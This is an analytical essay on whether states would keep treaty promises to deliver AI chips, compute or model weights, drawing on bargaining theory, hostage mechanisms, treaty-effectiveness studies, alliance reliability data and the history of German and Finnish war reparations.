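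This is closer to how treaty deliveries work, and it changes which deliveries are dangerous. A recipient that holds half of the resource, and would also lose 1 by fighting, has no credible threat until its odds of winning exceed 0.6. If a delivery keeps its odds below that level, the parties need only agree on a price. If a delivery raises its odds to 0.8, fighting would be worth 7 to the recipient, compared with 5 for its present half, so it can credibly demand more from the obligor. An obligor that has already been paid has even less reason to deliver. Its only incentives are the value of later cooperation and anything it would lose by defaulting.

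### How large a shift bargaining can survive

The result of 1.9 depends partly on the recipient's power to dictate terms, so a more generous recipient might make the deal possible. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) provides a test that doesn't depend on who makes the offers. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the *bargaining surplus*, the difference between the total to be divided and what the two sides could secure by fighting.

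In the example, the total is 10 and each side can secure 4, which leaves a surplus of 2. After the delivery, the recipient could secure 7, worth 6.3 today. This is a gain of 6.3 − 4 = 2.3, which is more than the surplus, so no believable split can make the obligor prefer delivery to a fight. The table repeats the calculation for smaller deliveries. In every case, the obligor enjoys the whole resource during the period of delivery, the best it could hope for.

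| Recipient's odds after delivery | Value to the obligor if the recipient then takes all it can | Value to the obligor if the recipient then leaves all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 4.51 | 6.31 |
| 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

If refusing means war, the obligor compares these figures with 4. It might accept a shift to 0.6 or 0.7 if it trusted the recipient to be generous, but it would refuse a shift to 0.8 even then. If the obligor can refuse without war, it compares the figures with 5 and also rejects the shift to 0.7.

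Fearon found that any sudden jump in the odds, however small, could cause a war between patient states if one of them was already dissatisfied. Powell traces this result to the assumption that war causes a fixed, one-time loss, which becomes trivial over a long enough future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute, the jump must be at least d/(1−d) to make fighting certain. A jump of 0.3 is large enough only if war would destroy less than about 23% of the total.

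A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than that. The prospect of such losses makes deliveries safer for the obligor by weakening the threats a stronger recipient could make later. If war destroyed 40% of everything, a recipient with a 0.8 chance of winning could expect only 0.48 of the original total from fighting, slightly less than the half it already has. The recipient might still use its new strength in ways short of war, such as cyberattacks or commercial pressure, which these models leave out.

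Better information does not cure a commitment problem. In Powell's main historical example, British leaders made concessions in 1938, when they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, they grew more confident that they faced an adversary they were unwilling to satisfy, and they stopped conceding. Thorough inspections could likewise lead the obligor under a delivery treaty to stop delivering, if they convinced it that the recipient intended to use the goods against it.

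### Bargaining over power itself

If a delivery would make the recipient too strong, the recipient could offer to give up some other source of strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models this offer over two periods. States bargain over the benefits and, separately, over the military resources that determine their odds of winning a war. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the expected shift in power, because the rising state can hand over enough resources in the first period to make its promise about the second believable.

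Chadefaux gives several cases in which states limited their own power. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones to end a naval race. In 1951, France, Germany and four other states put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that Germany's recovery would not frighten its neighbours.

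A state that is owed a model's weights could likewise surrender some of its chips on the day it receives them. Its odds might then rise from 0.5 to 0.55 rather than 0.8, and the obligor might accept. But the recipient would have less hardware on which to run the model. Chadefaux's proof assumes that resources bring no benefit except power, which is reasonable for cannons but much less so for compute, since a state can use the same chips for drug research and weapons design.

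Chadefaux also considers the harder case in which the same asset provides both benefits and power. Bargaining can then fail if one state values the future more than the other. A declining state that cares about the future wants large concessions now to make up for being weaker later, and an impatient rising state won't grant them. He doubts, for example, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He also notes that states cannot hand over morale, training or experience, and that a third country can disrupt a bargain between two others.

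His cases support the claim that states sometimes negotiate over power, but they are weaker evidence about deliveries. In most of them, states gave up weapons or kept them away from a border rather than giving them to a rival. Warships, which the Washington treaty limited, are also easy to count. Those limits lasted about fourteen years, until Japan's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1936.

### Economic hostages

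An obligor can also make its promise more believable by putting something it values at risk. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought the old practice of exchanging hostages into economics, where a hostage is an asset that a party loses if it breaks its promise. He links such commitments to irreversible, specialised investments and stresses that the parties make them reciprocally to support exchange. For example, a state gives its partner a hostage if it builds a data centre that can run only on electricity from the partner's dam.

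In the earlier example, the hostage must cover the gap between the cost of delivery and the value of later cooperation. In the shortage, delivery costs 30. A government with a δ of 0.9 values later cooperation at 18, so it delivers if it would also lose an asset worth at least 12 by refusing. A less patient government, with a δ of 0.8, values cooperation at 8 and would need to risk 22. Either hostage would be larger than needed in an ordinary year, when delivery costs only 10, so the government will be reluctant to post it in advance.

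The holder of a hostage can also cheat, by keeping the asset after the obligor has delivered everything it owed. If the asset is worth 15 to each side and the holder expects to gain only 10 from further cooperation, the holder does best to keep it. If the asset is worth 15 to the obligor but only 3 to the holder, the holder has good reason to return it. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the obligor and little to the holder. Cash is a poor hostage unless a trustworthy third party holds it. A specialised factory that only its owner can operate is a better one.

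The holder of a hostage must also be willing to carry out the threat. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells of John Marshal, a twelfth-century English nobleman who gave King Stephen his son William as a hostage, then double-crossed him by preparing for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated William's value to John, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. A government that holds a foreign-owned data centre might also hesitate to destroy it if its own hospitals relied on it.

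### Sharing after one side has won

Some researchers expect AI to produce the most extreme shift in power, with one country building systems far more capable than humans and leaving its rivals behind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance that whoever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They reason that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them.

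This follows if states dislike risk. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that 20% is worth about 0.45 and everything is worth 1. A 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2, so the underdog prefers a guaranteed 20%. The favourite also prefers the guarantee, because a certain 80% is worth 0.89 to it and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8. With these values, both sides would accept any guaranteed share for the underdog between 4% and 36%. This range shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. If the underdog's chance falls to 5%, for example, the range is between 0.25% and just under 10%.

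MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the winner will have no incentive to share once it has won. Under the repeated-game condition, a winner that no longer needs anything from the loser gains nothing from later cooperation, so even a very patient winner would refuse to share. They therefore say the agreement must be *binding* from the start. They also hope new technology for making commitments and enforcing treaties will help, but it would have to exist before the race ends.

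*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines that difficulty more closely, asking how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. A promise to share is probably harder to secure than this promise of restraint, because a winner can break a promise to share by doing nothing.

Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt such promises. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. A winner that owed 200 units of a transformed economy would not hand them over to recover a hostage worth 12. The promising state's aims may also change, because new leaders take office or because power alters the old ones, so its good intentions today are weak evidence that it will keep its promise.

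Several familiar remedies fail for these reasons. Spending money now to signal good faith doesn't distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one, since the aggressive state has more to gain from being left alone until it wins. Public pledges expose a leader to criticism for breaking them, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments might have no means left to punish the breach.

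They find hostages more promising, at least in theory. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party that releases them only if it keeps its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, however, an aggressive state could wait until then and attack. They therefore propose housing many AI chips in a country the United States has little control over, and letting the United States use them remotely for as long as it keeps its promise. This solves the timing problem, but the right number of chips remains unclear, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back by force. The chips are also as useful to the host as to the owner, which gives the host a motive to seize them. They would be better hostages if a device let the host destroy them but not run them.

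Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about cases where rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, doubt that the United States will obtain one, or expect it to be temporary. Modest assurances might then be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. This helps a state that only wants to feel safe for the next few years, but it does less for a state that has been promised a fifth of the benefits, because that state has to actually receive them.

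### Quantities that nobody has measured

All these results depend on numbers the modellers chose. Chadefaux concedes that discount rates are hard to observe and that linking them to types of government is risky, although he suspects that autocrats are more patient than democratic leaders. The odds of winning a war are just as uncertain. Military historians can use evidence from past wars to argue about what a river or a mountain pass was worth, but there is no such evidence yet on how much a copy of a leading model adds to a state's chances, or whether ten smaller deliveries would add more or less than one large one.

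Fearon, Powell and Chadefaux mostly treat each state as a single actor that knows the other's costs and aims. Powell shows that bargaining between domestic factions can also lead to a war that would not have occurred if each state had acted as one. A government that promises AI chips must deal with the companies that own them, and with generals and legislators who may value them differently. The basic models also include only two states, whereas the United States would have to consider how weights delivered to one ally might reach others.

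This makes the models hard to test against a single case. If a state fails to deliver, it may have been impatient, delivery may have harmed it more than outsiders realised, or it may have expected little from future cooperation. In the opening example, a government with a δ of 0.85 keeps its promise and one with a δ of 0.82 breaks it, and no known method measures a government's patience that finely.

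## Statistical studies of whether states keep costly promises

Researchers can seldom tell from a single broken promise why a government broke it. With many promises, they can compare those that require large sacrifices with those that require small ones, or treaties that carry penalties with treaties that don't. The data are necessarily crude, because researchers record a whole treaty or war as one row in a spreadsheet.

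### Which treaties have measurable effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest review of quantitative studies of what treaties have achieved. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, as Hoffman recounts in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies into overall estimates, a method called meta-analysis. The review covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out bilateral supply agreements, which probably resemble an AI delivery most closely.

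The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to foreign investment. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A tariff cut of 10 points with a standard error of 5 and a cut of 1 point with a standard error of 0.5 both score 2. A high score is therefore good evidence that a treaty had an effect, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect.

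Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, increased foreign direct investment. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect as groups. States that ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights records and more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

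These results concern how treaties change what states do, which is different from whether states comply. A state can comply fully with a treaty that requires only what it already does, and a state that misses an ambitious target may still have done far more than it would have without the treaty. The difference matters below because most of the optimistic evidence on treaties concerns compliance.

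Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, worked better than those without. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields without enforcement mechanisms are unlikely to be worth the effort.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from very few treaties. Yun reports enforcement mechanisms in nine of the 20 treaties on trade and finance, two of the five on the environment, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security. The finding about enforcement outside trade therefore seems to rest on comparing two environmental treaties with 31 treaties that had no such mechanism. Anything else those two had in common could explain their success.

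The count also covers only the treaties' written provisions. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, points out that security institutions often lack formal enforcement, yet states that violate their rules still face sanctions and sometimes military attack. Other states decide case by case whom to punish. Some of the 28 treaties without enforcement clauses may therefore have been enforced irregularly.

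Oversight may similarly have performed poorly because most oversight is weak. The main monitoring tool under the international health rules is a report that each government writes about itself, and *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary on the new pandemic agreement, calls such reports open to manipulation. Outside evaluations exist, but governments can decline them. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre would learn much more than a reader of self-reports, so the review doesn't show that inspection is useless for a delivery duty.

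Studies that measured change from the date of signature found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. Governments may also sign once they have already decided to change course. Either explanation is discouraging for an obligee, because it normally has no claim to a delivery until the treaty is in force.

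### Promises to fight for an ally

A promise to defend an ally is an in-kind obligation that uses up the promising state's soldiers, ships and ammunition. Political scientists have counted how often states keep such promises by listing wars that should have activated an alliance and checking what each ally did. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares the main counts.

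In the 1980s, Alan Sabrosky did one of the earliest studies of whether states keep their alliance commitments, and found that they rarely joined their allies' wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read what each treaty required and found that states kept their commitments at almost three times the rate Sabrosky had reported. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, updated the data and extended them to 2003.

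| Count | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty specifically requires | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty specifically requires | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Defending the ally as the treaty requires | 41% |

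Storm gives Sabrosky's figure as 27% in the main text and 20% in a footnote, but either is far below 74.5%.

A hypothetical set of ten wars shows how coding rules alone can produce such a gap. In three wars, the ally fights as promised. In two, it stays out because its treaty covers only a different enemy. In three, it promised only not to attack its partner, and it doesn't. In the last two, it promised to fight but doesn't. If a researcher counts only allies that fight, the rate is three out of ten, or 30%. If the researcher instead checks what each treaty required, the two wars not covered are excluded and the rate is six kept promises out of eight, or 75%.

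However, the ally kept only three out of five (60%) of the promises to fight that came due. The 75% rate also counts three promises that only required the ally not to attack. The rate for defence pacts is therefore a better starting point for costly deliveries, although it is the lowest figure Berkemeier and Fuhrmann obtained with the newer method in the table.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also report that reliability differed sharply before and after the Second World War. An average of 50% can hide such a difference. For example, states would have the same average if they kept 60 of 80 promises before the war and 10 of 60 after it. Storm also mentions an unpublished paper that found a rate of 52% for 1816 to 1991. Part of the fall from 74.5% may still come from corrections to the older cases, because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann both revised and extended the data.

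In their data, the United States has not kept any alliance commitment since 1945. Storm finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that most American alliances have lasted, and attributes much of the result to the method. The researchers count only wars between states, which have been fairly rare since 1945, and they count a commitment as kept only if the ally enters the war. The usual coding therefore records a broken promise in 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan and the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys but did not join the fighting.

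The exact wording of a treaty can also determine whether a state owes its ally help. The United States had limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a Cold War alliance, to communist aggression. It therefore owed Pakistan, another member, nothing under that treaty when Pakistan fought India in 1971, though Storm notes that a separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence.

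Deliveries should be easier to score. If a state ships 6,000 of the 10,000 chips it owes, a researcher could record 60% delivered instead of choosing between "kept" and "broken". The researcher would need to record the quality of the chips separately.

Alliance data have another weakness that matters less for deliveries. An enemy that expects an ally to come to the rescue may not attack, and then the promise never enters the sample. Attacks are more likely where the enemy doubts the ally, so the rates above probably understate how reliable alliances are in general. But the political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that alliances in peaceful regions are rarely broken because they are rarely tested, and that strategic conditions explain reliability better than democracy or shared values do. A duty to ship goods every month is tested every month, whatever any enemy believes. A duty that begins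 only in an emergency is more like an alliance, since it may fall due when the obligor wants the goods for itself.

Fighting a war is a far greater burden than shipping chips, which is a reason to expect states to keep delivery promises more often than the 41% found for alliance promises. But a state that fights for an ally is usually resisting an enemy they share, whereas a state that gives model weights to a rival strengthens the country it worries about most, which is a reason to expect lower compliance. The alliance figures therefore don't set a minimum or maximum for compliance with AI delivery promises. They show that even friendly states often break formal, public promises to each other when keeping them is burdensome.

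### Easy promises and hard ones

Many scholars who studied treaties in the early 1990s were more optimistic, finding that states generally comply even where nobody enforces the treaty. The American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, lack of capacity, or social or economic changes that governments cannot control. They recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They thought retaliation could start a long series of counter-retaliations. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them calling the effort to write deterrent sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

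Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this the managerial school. They accepted that compliance was high but disputed the reason. In their analogy, a school board member counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm, without noticing that orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break.

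Suppose states sign 80 promises that demand little of them and keep 76, and sign four costly promises and keep one. Their overall rate is 77 out of 84, or 92%. An observer who sees only this total would greatly overestimate the chance that states will keep the next costly promise, and would learn nothing about the costly promises that states considered but never made.

Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. They can sustain a tariff cut of 5% if each threatens to suspend the agreement for two periods after a breach. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the threatened suspension has to be longer. Even a threat to end cooperation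 permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Several well-known treaties were shallow by this measure. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly its existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. States made most of the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying gases before they had ratified it.

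But some deep arms treaties had little enforcement. The first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, and Downs and colleagues concede that it may be a real exception. They point out, though, that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept without a treaty. Scholars of the managerial school could answer that security follows different rules from trade or the environment.

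In trade, enforcement became stronger as states took on greater obligations. Under the old GATT procedure, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members had used authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. This fits the argument well but doesn't prove that the deeper cuts required the stronger procedure. The United States later blocked the Appellate Body, which suggests that a powerful state may dismantle enforcement once it starts to lose from it.

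Breaches are better evidence of motive than compliance rates are. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons each, although the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Both navies could have built smaller ships. Ambiguity did contribute to the dispute over Japan's Pacific islands, because the treaty banned fortifications there without defining them. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

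The managerial explanation would fit some failures to deliver computing time. A state whose new data centre has no grid connection needs engineers and money more than punishment. A state that fills its quota with old chips is using an ambiguity that better drafting would remove. But neither incapacity nor ambiguity explains why a state would deliver when it has chips to spare and stop when it needs them all. For duties that weaken the state performing them, the argument of Downs and colleagues is more convincing, and better drafting or technical help would solve only part of the problem.

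None of these samples includes a duty to share AI systems, and few of their treaties involve transferring a strategic technology. The idea of depth is still useful, because negotiators can estimate what the obligor would supply without a treaty. If its companies already sell chips and model access to the obligee's citizens, a promise to continue is shallow. Ten years of perfect delivery would then be weak evidence that the same government would hand over weights it would otherwise keep secret.

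Comparisons between treaty designs have a similar problem. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* finds that states adjust the precision of alliance treaties, and the institutions they build around them, to how reliable they expect their partners to be. If states write the most detailed treaties with the partners they trust least, such treaties may fail often even though the details help.

The political scientist Jana von Stein had argued that treaties mostly screen states, because those that sign were already inclined to comply. In reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) tried to reduce this kind of bias by using matching, which compares states that accepted a duty with similar states that did not, and they still found that treaties constrained behaviour. Matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can observe, however, and they can rarely observe a government's private willingness to bear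 the cost of a delivery.

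## War reparations paid in goods

Records of war reparations show month by month what happens when a state owes goods it would rather keep, which averages over many treaties do not. They are this detailed because the victors counted the coal, ships and telegraph poles as they arrived. After the First World War, Germany fell short so often that French and Belgian troops occupied its main industrial region. Finland owed ships and machinery to the Soviet Union after the Second World War and delivered the last of them in 1952.

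### German duties under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, required Germany to pay part of its reparations in kind. The value of the goods counted towards a total debt that the Allies fixed in 1921 at 132 billion gold marks. A Reparation Commission set the quantities and dates and decided whether Germany was in default. France, Britain, Italy and Belgium voted on German matters. The United States never ratified the treaty and sent only an observer, which left four voters, and the French chairman could break a tie.

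Coal was the largest continuing duty. According to *Annex V (1 to 10)* in the U.S. State Department's annotated edition of the treaty, France could claim 7 million tons a year for ten years, plus up to 20 million a year at first to replace the output of its wrecked northern mines. Belgium could claim 8 million tons a year and Italy 4.5 million, rising to 8.5 million. Excluding Luxembourg's share, these claims totaled up to 39.5 million tons in the first year. But the Commission could postpone or cancel deliveries that would "interfere unduly with the industrial requirements of Germany". In August 1919 the body preparing the Commission's work settled for 1.66 million tons a month, about half the maximum.

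Germany also had to surrender every merchant ship of 1,600 gross tons or more, and half the tonnage of those between 1,000 and 1,600. According to the U.S. State Department's *Annex III (1 to 9)*, Allied officials found about 27 cases in which German owners had tried to register a lower tonnage by remeasuring or rebuilding a ship. These attempts did little to protect the fleet. Germany had handed over 1.77 million tons by the day the treaty took effect, and the total reached nearly 2.6 million by the end of 1922.

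The Commission could take up to half of Germany's existing dyestuff stock and then up to a quarter of its dyestuff production until 1925, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex VI (1 to 5)*. The table compares some of these duties with deliveries. It also includes timber for France and cattle, which come from the U.S. State Department's *Annex II (1 to 23)* and *Annex IV (1 to 7)*.

| Goods | Period | Owed or requested | Delivered | Share |
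|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, all recipients | January 1920 – January 1922 | 53.2 million tons | 37.6 million tons | 71% |
| Coal under the Spa agreement | August 1920 – January 1921 | 12 million tons | 11.3 million tons | 94% |
| Dyestuffs from stock | 1919 – September 1920 | 10,761 tons | 9,890 tons | 92% |
| Sawn timber for France | 1922, to 15 December | 55,000 cubic metres | 35,000 cubic metres | 64% |
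| Telegraph poles for France | 1922, to 15 December | 200,000 | 65,000 | 32.5% |
| Cattle | To the end of 1922 | 927,675 | 174,208 | 19% |

The cattle figure overstates the failure because it measures deliveries against the creditors' requests, which the Commission could reduce to protect Germany's own food supply. The dyestuffs figure measures deliveries against the most the Commission could have taken.

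### The coal agreement at Spa

In May 1920 the Commission raised Poland's monthly share of Upper Silesian coal from 250,000 to 450,000 tons. Both Germany and Poland claimed Upper Silesia. Germany, already behind on coal deliveries from the Ruhr, its main coalfield, responded by cutting them. The U.S. State Department calls the increase in Poland's share a pretext for the cut. The Commission declared a default on 30 June, and two weeks later the Allies and Germany signed a new coal protocol at Spa, in Belgium.

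Germany promised 2 million tons of coal a month for six months from August. The Allies paid a cash premium of five gold marks on each ton that came by rail or inland waterway, in return for the right to demand particular grades. Germany had to spend the premium on food for its miners.

The Allies also lent Germany money against the coal. Under the treaty, Germany received credit for overland deliveries only at its low domestic price, though it could have sold the same coal abroad for more. The Spa advances covered the gap between the domestic and export prices. John Maynard Keynes's *A revision of the treaty* reprints the terms, under which the Allies paid at the end of each month according to the tons delivered. The advances came to about 361 million gold marks, or roughly 32 marks a ton, while the credit averaged about 20 marks a ton.

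The protocol also provided that the Allies would occupy more German territory, in the Ruhr or elsewhere, if deliveries for August, September and October fell short of 6 million tons. The German delegates signed with a reservation about the article containing this threat.

By the end of January, Germany was 661,000 tons short of the 12 million it owed. If the two sets of figures count coal in the same way, it delivered 94% of what it owed during the six months of the Spa agreement and about 64% in the other nineteen months up to January 1922. Deliveries began to slip in November, just after the three months to which the threat applied, although the advances continued. This suggests that the threat mattered as well as the money, but Germans also needed more coal at home in winter, which may have contributed to the slip.

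### From missing timber to the occupation of the Ruhr

The coal shortfall was one reason the Allies occupied Duisburg and Düsseldorf, on the edge of the Ruhr, in March 1921. The larger crisis began in October 1922, when France asked the Commission to declare Germany in default on its timber orders for the year. The historian Sally Marks points out that Germany itself had proposed the timber quota.

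On 26 December the Commission agreed unanimously that Germany had not filled the orders. It then decided, with Britain voting against, that this was a default. It also ruled that day that "default" meant "voluntary default", the treaty's condition for reprisals. The members disagreed about why the telegraph poles were missing and what to do about it, but they did not need better inspection to establish the shortfall.

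The Commission had announced a milder remedy in March 1922. If German obstruction prevented deliveries, Germany would owe an equivalent sum in cash at the end of the year. But Germany was already asking to postpone its cash payments, so France had little reason to expect the money.

The Commission declared a further default on coal on 9 January 1923, and French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr two days later. The French premier, Raymond Poincaré, had preferred economic sanctions imposed jointly with Britain, but Britain refused. Poincaré wanted coal for French steelworks, and Marks argues that he also wanted to stop Germany from setting a precedent for ignoring the treaty.

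The German government adopted a policy of passive resistance, ordering its officials not to cooperate and supporting strikers. Railway workers walked out, and some removed the signs from stations and signal boxes. The coal owners' syndicate moved its headquarters and records out of the occupied area. France at first obtained less coal than it had before the invasion. It brought in its own railway staff, but they needed months to get the trains running properly.

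Germany paid for the resistance by printing money. The government covered 60 to 100% of wages in the Ruhr. The mark fell from 17,000 to the dollar in January 1923 to 4.2 trillion. A new government under Gustav Stresemann ended the resistance that September.

The U.S. State Department puts the occupiers' takings at 928 million gold marks, of which 504 million was seizures and 424 million was cash. Much of this only covered the cost of the occupying armies, so the net gain was modest at best. Like the wars in the bargaining models, the occupation destroyed far more than it transferred. Estimates of the damage to the Ruhr's economy range from 3.5 to 4 billion gold marks, about four times the gross takings, and an estimated 137 civilians died.

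### Why Germany fell short

Some of the shortfall arose because Germany was unable to deliver. German coal production had fallen, miners were short of food, and disorder in Upper Silesia interrupted supplies in 1921. Keynes thought the full coal quotas were physically impossible to meet, and the Allies effectively conceded this when they halved the quotas. The German delegation had also warned in 1919 that Germany could not hand over large numbers of dairy cows until its herds recovered.

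Marks and other historians give more weight to unwillingness. Germany kept exporting coal to Austria and Switzerland while it was behind on reparations, until the Commission restricted those exports in December 1921. Joseph Wirth, chancellor from May 1921, adopted a "policy of fulfilment", under which Germany tried to meet the demands partly to show that it couldn't. Most historians now think Germany could have paid considerably more if its leaders had been willing. That debate is mainly about money, however, and a country that has run out of foreign currency can still be able to produce goods such as telegraph poles.

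After the Allies at Spa offered food and loans and threatened occupation, Germany supplied nearly 2 million tons of coal a month, which counts against the claim that it was unable to supply that much. But the original treaty required 3.3 million tons a month, so Keynes could still have been right about the full quotas and Marks about many of the later defaults.

Officials and companies sometimes had different interests. According to the U.S. State Department, by the end of 1920 German authorities had received more than 10,000 proposals from suppliers willing to provide machine tools on Allied terms, and had failed to pass them on. Coal owners had less reason to cooperate, because Ruhr coal supplied French steelworks that competed with German ones. A delivery could therefore reduce Germany's relative capability as well as its fuel supply. During the occupation, the French arrested the steel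 magnate Fritz Thyssen for refusing to deliver coal.

Another obstacle was that the Allies built up their own dye industries after the war. The Commission soon had simple German dyes that no government wanted, and it sold them back to the German manufacturers at 75% of the list price, according to the U.S. State Department. In 1922 the American importing agency gave up its right to order reparation dyes.

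The Allies also ordered fewer new ships than the treaty allowed. They could order up to 200,000 tons a year from German yards, but they agreed to 124,260 tons for the first year, required only 12,000 for the next, and then dropped plans for 40,000 a year. The tonnage they chose not to order was not a German failure to deliver. An obligee may stop wanting a delivery because free or cheap goods hurt its own producers.

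### Private contracts and the Dawes Plan

From June 1921, the creditors could turn an ordinary private contract into a reparation order, which made German companies want to deliver. A French buyer agreed terms with a German supplier, the German government paid the supplier, and the Commission credited Germany with the value of the goods. Under agreements made in 1922, a contract became final 14 days after the parties notified the Commission and the German office for war debts.

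Buyers and suppliers made thousands of these contracts. The German treasury still bore the cost, but the company that owned the goods now earned money by handing them over. This gave companies less reason to resist, but it could not help if the government refused to pay.

The Dawes Plan, named after the American banker Charles Dawes, took effect on 1 September 1924 and changed Germany's payments and the penalties for default. Germany was to pay 1 billion marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth, and received a foreign loan of 800 million marks. Any member of the Commission who lost a vote on default could appeal to three independent arbitrators under an American president. The experts behind the plan wanted sanctions only for a "flagrant failure" to meet its conditions. The last French troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

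Coal deliveries also became more flexible. Governments agreed quarterly programmes that varied with the season, the recipients' needs and the available supply. In the summer of 1929, for example, Germany owed France 1 million tons a month and Italy 570,000. Together, all deliveries in kind made up about 52% of the payments credited to Germany under the plan.

Germany met its obligations under the Dawes Plan, but this is weak evidence that it had become more willing to make sacrifices, because foreign loans, mostly American, financed much of what it paid, and it later repudiated many of them. By 1929 German exporters were so used to reparation orders that a new group of experts recommended phasing out the orders over ten years to avoid disrupting trade. The Depression ended the payments much sooner. They were suspended in 1931 and did not resume after the Lausanne Conference of 1932.

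### Finland's ships and machinery

Finland's armistice with the Soviet Union in September 1944 required it to deliver goods worth $300 million over six years. At the 1938 prices used in the calculation, this was one and a half times Finland's exports in that year, according to *The Political Economy of Post-War Finland, 1945-1952* (Pihkala 1999). An appendix quoted on the Finnish website Gamla Hamn called for a separate agreement specifying the goods and exact delivery times for each year.

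The programme made it hard for Finland to comply only on paper. A complex item such as a ship counted only when it was complete, and the Soviet Union could cancel a consignment it had already accepted if it later found defects. Finland owed a fine of 5% a month for late deliveries, even if the cause was outside its control. A ship worth $1 million that arrived three months late would add $150,000 to the bill, assuming the fines did not compound. Fines totalled only $442,000, about 0.2% of the final debt, and Finland paid $175,000 of that.

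Most of what Finland owed was goods it had rarely exported. Mitrunen (2024), in *War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility*, calculates that metal products made up 62% of the Soviet demand but only 2% of Finnish exports in the decade before the war. In 1945 Finland therefore relied on what it already had. About 60% of that year's deliveries were wood and paper, and most of the rest were ships from its existing merchant fleet.

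At the end of 1945 the Soviet Union extended the schedule from six years to eight, and in July 1948 it halved the amount still outstanding. This reduced the total debt to $226.5 million, about three-quarters of the original. Finland delivered the reduced total in full, and Finland 100 dates the last delivery to 18 September 1952.

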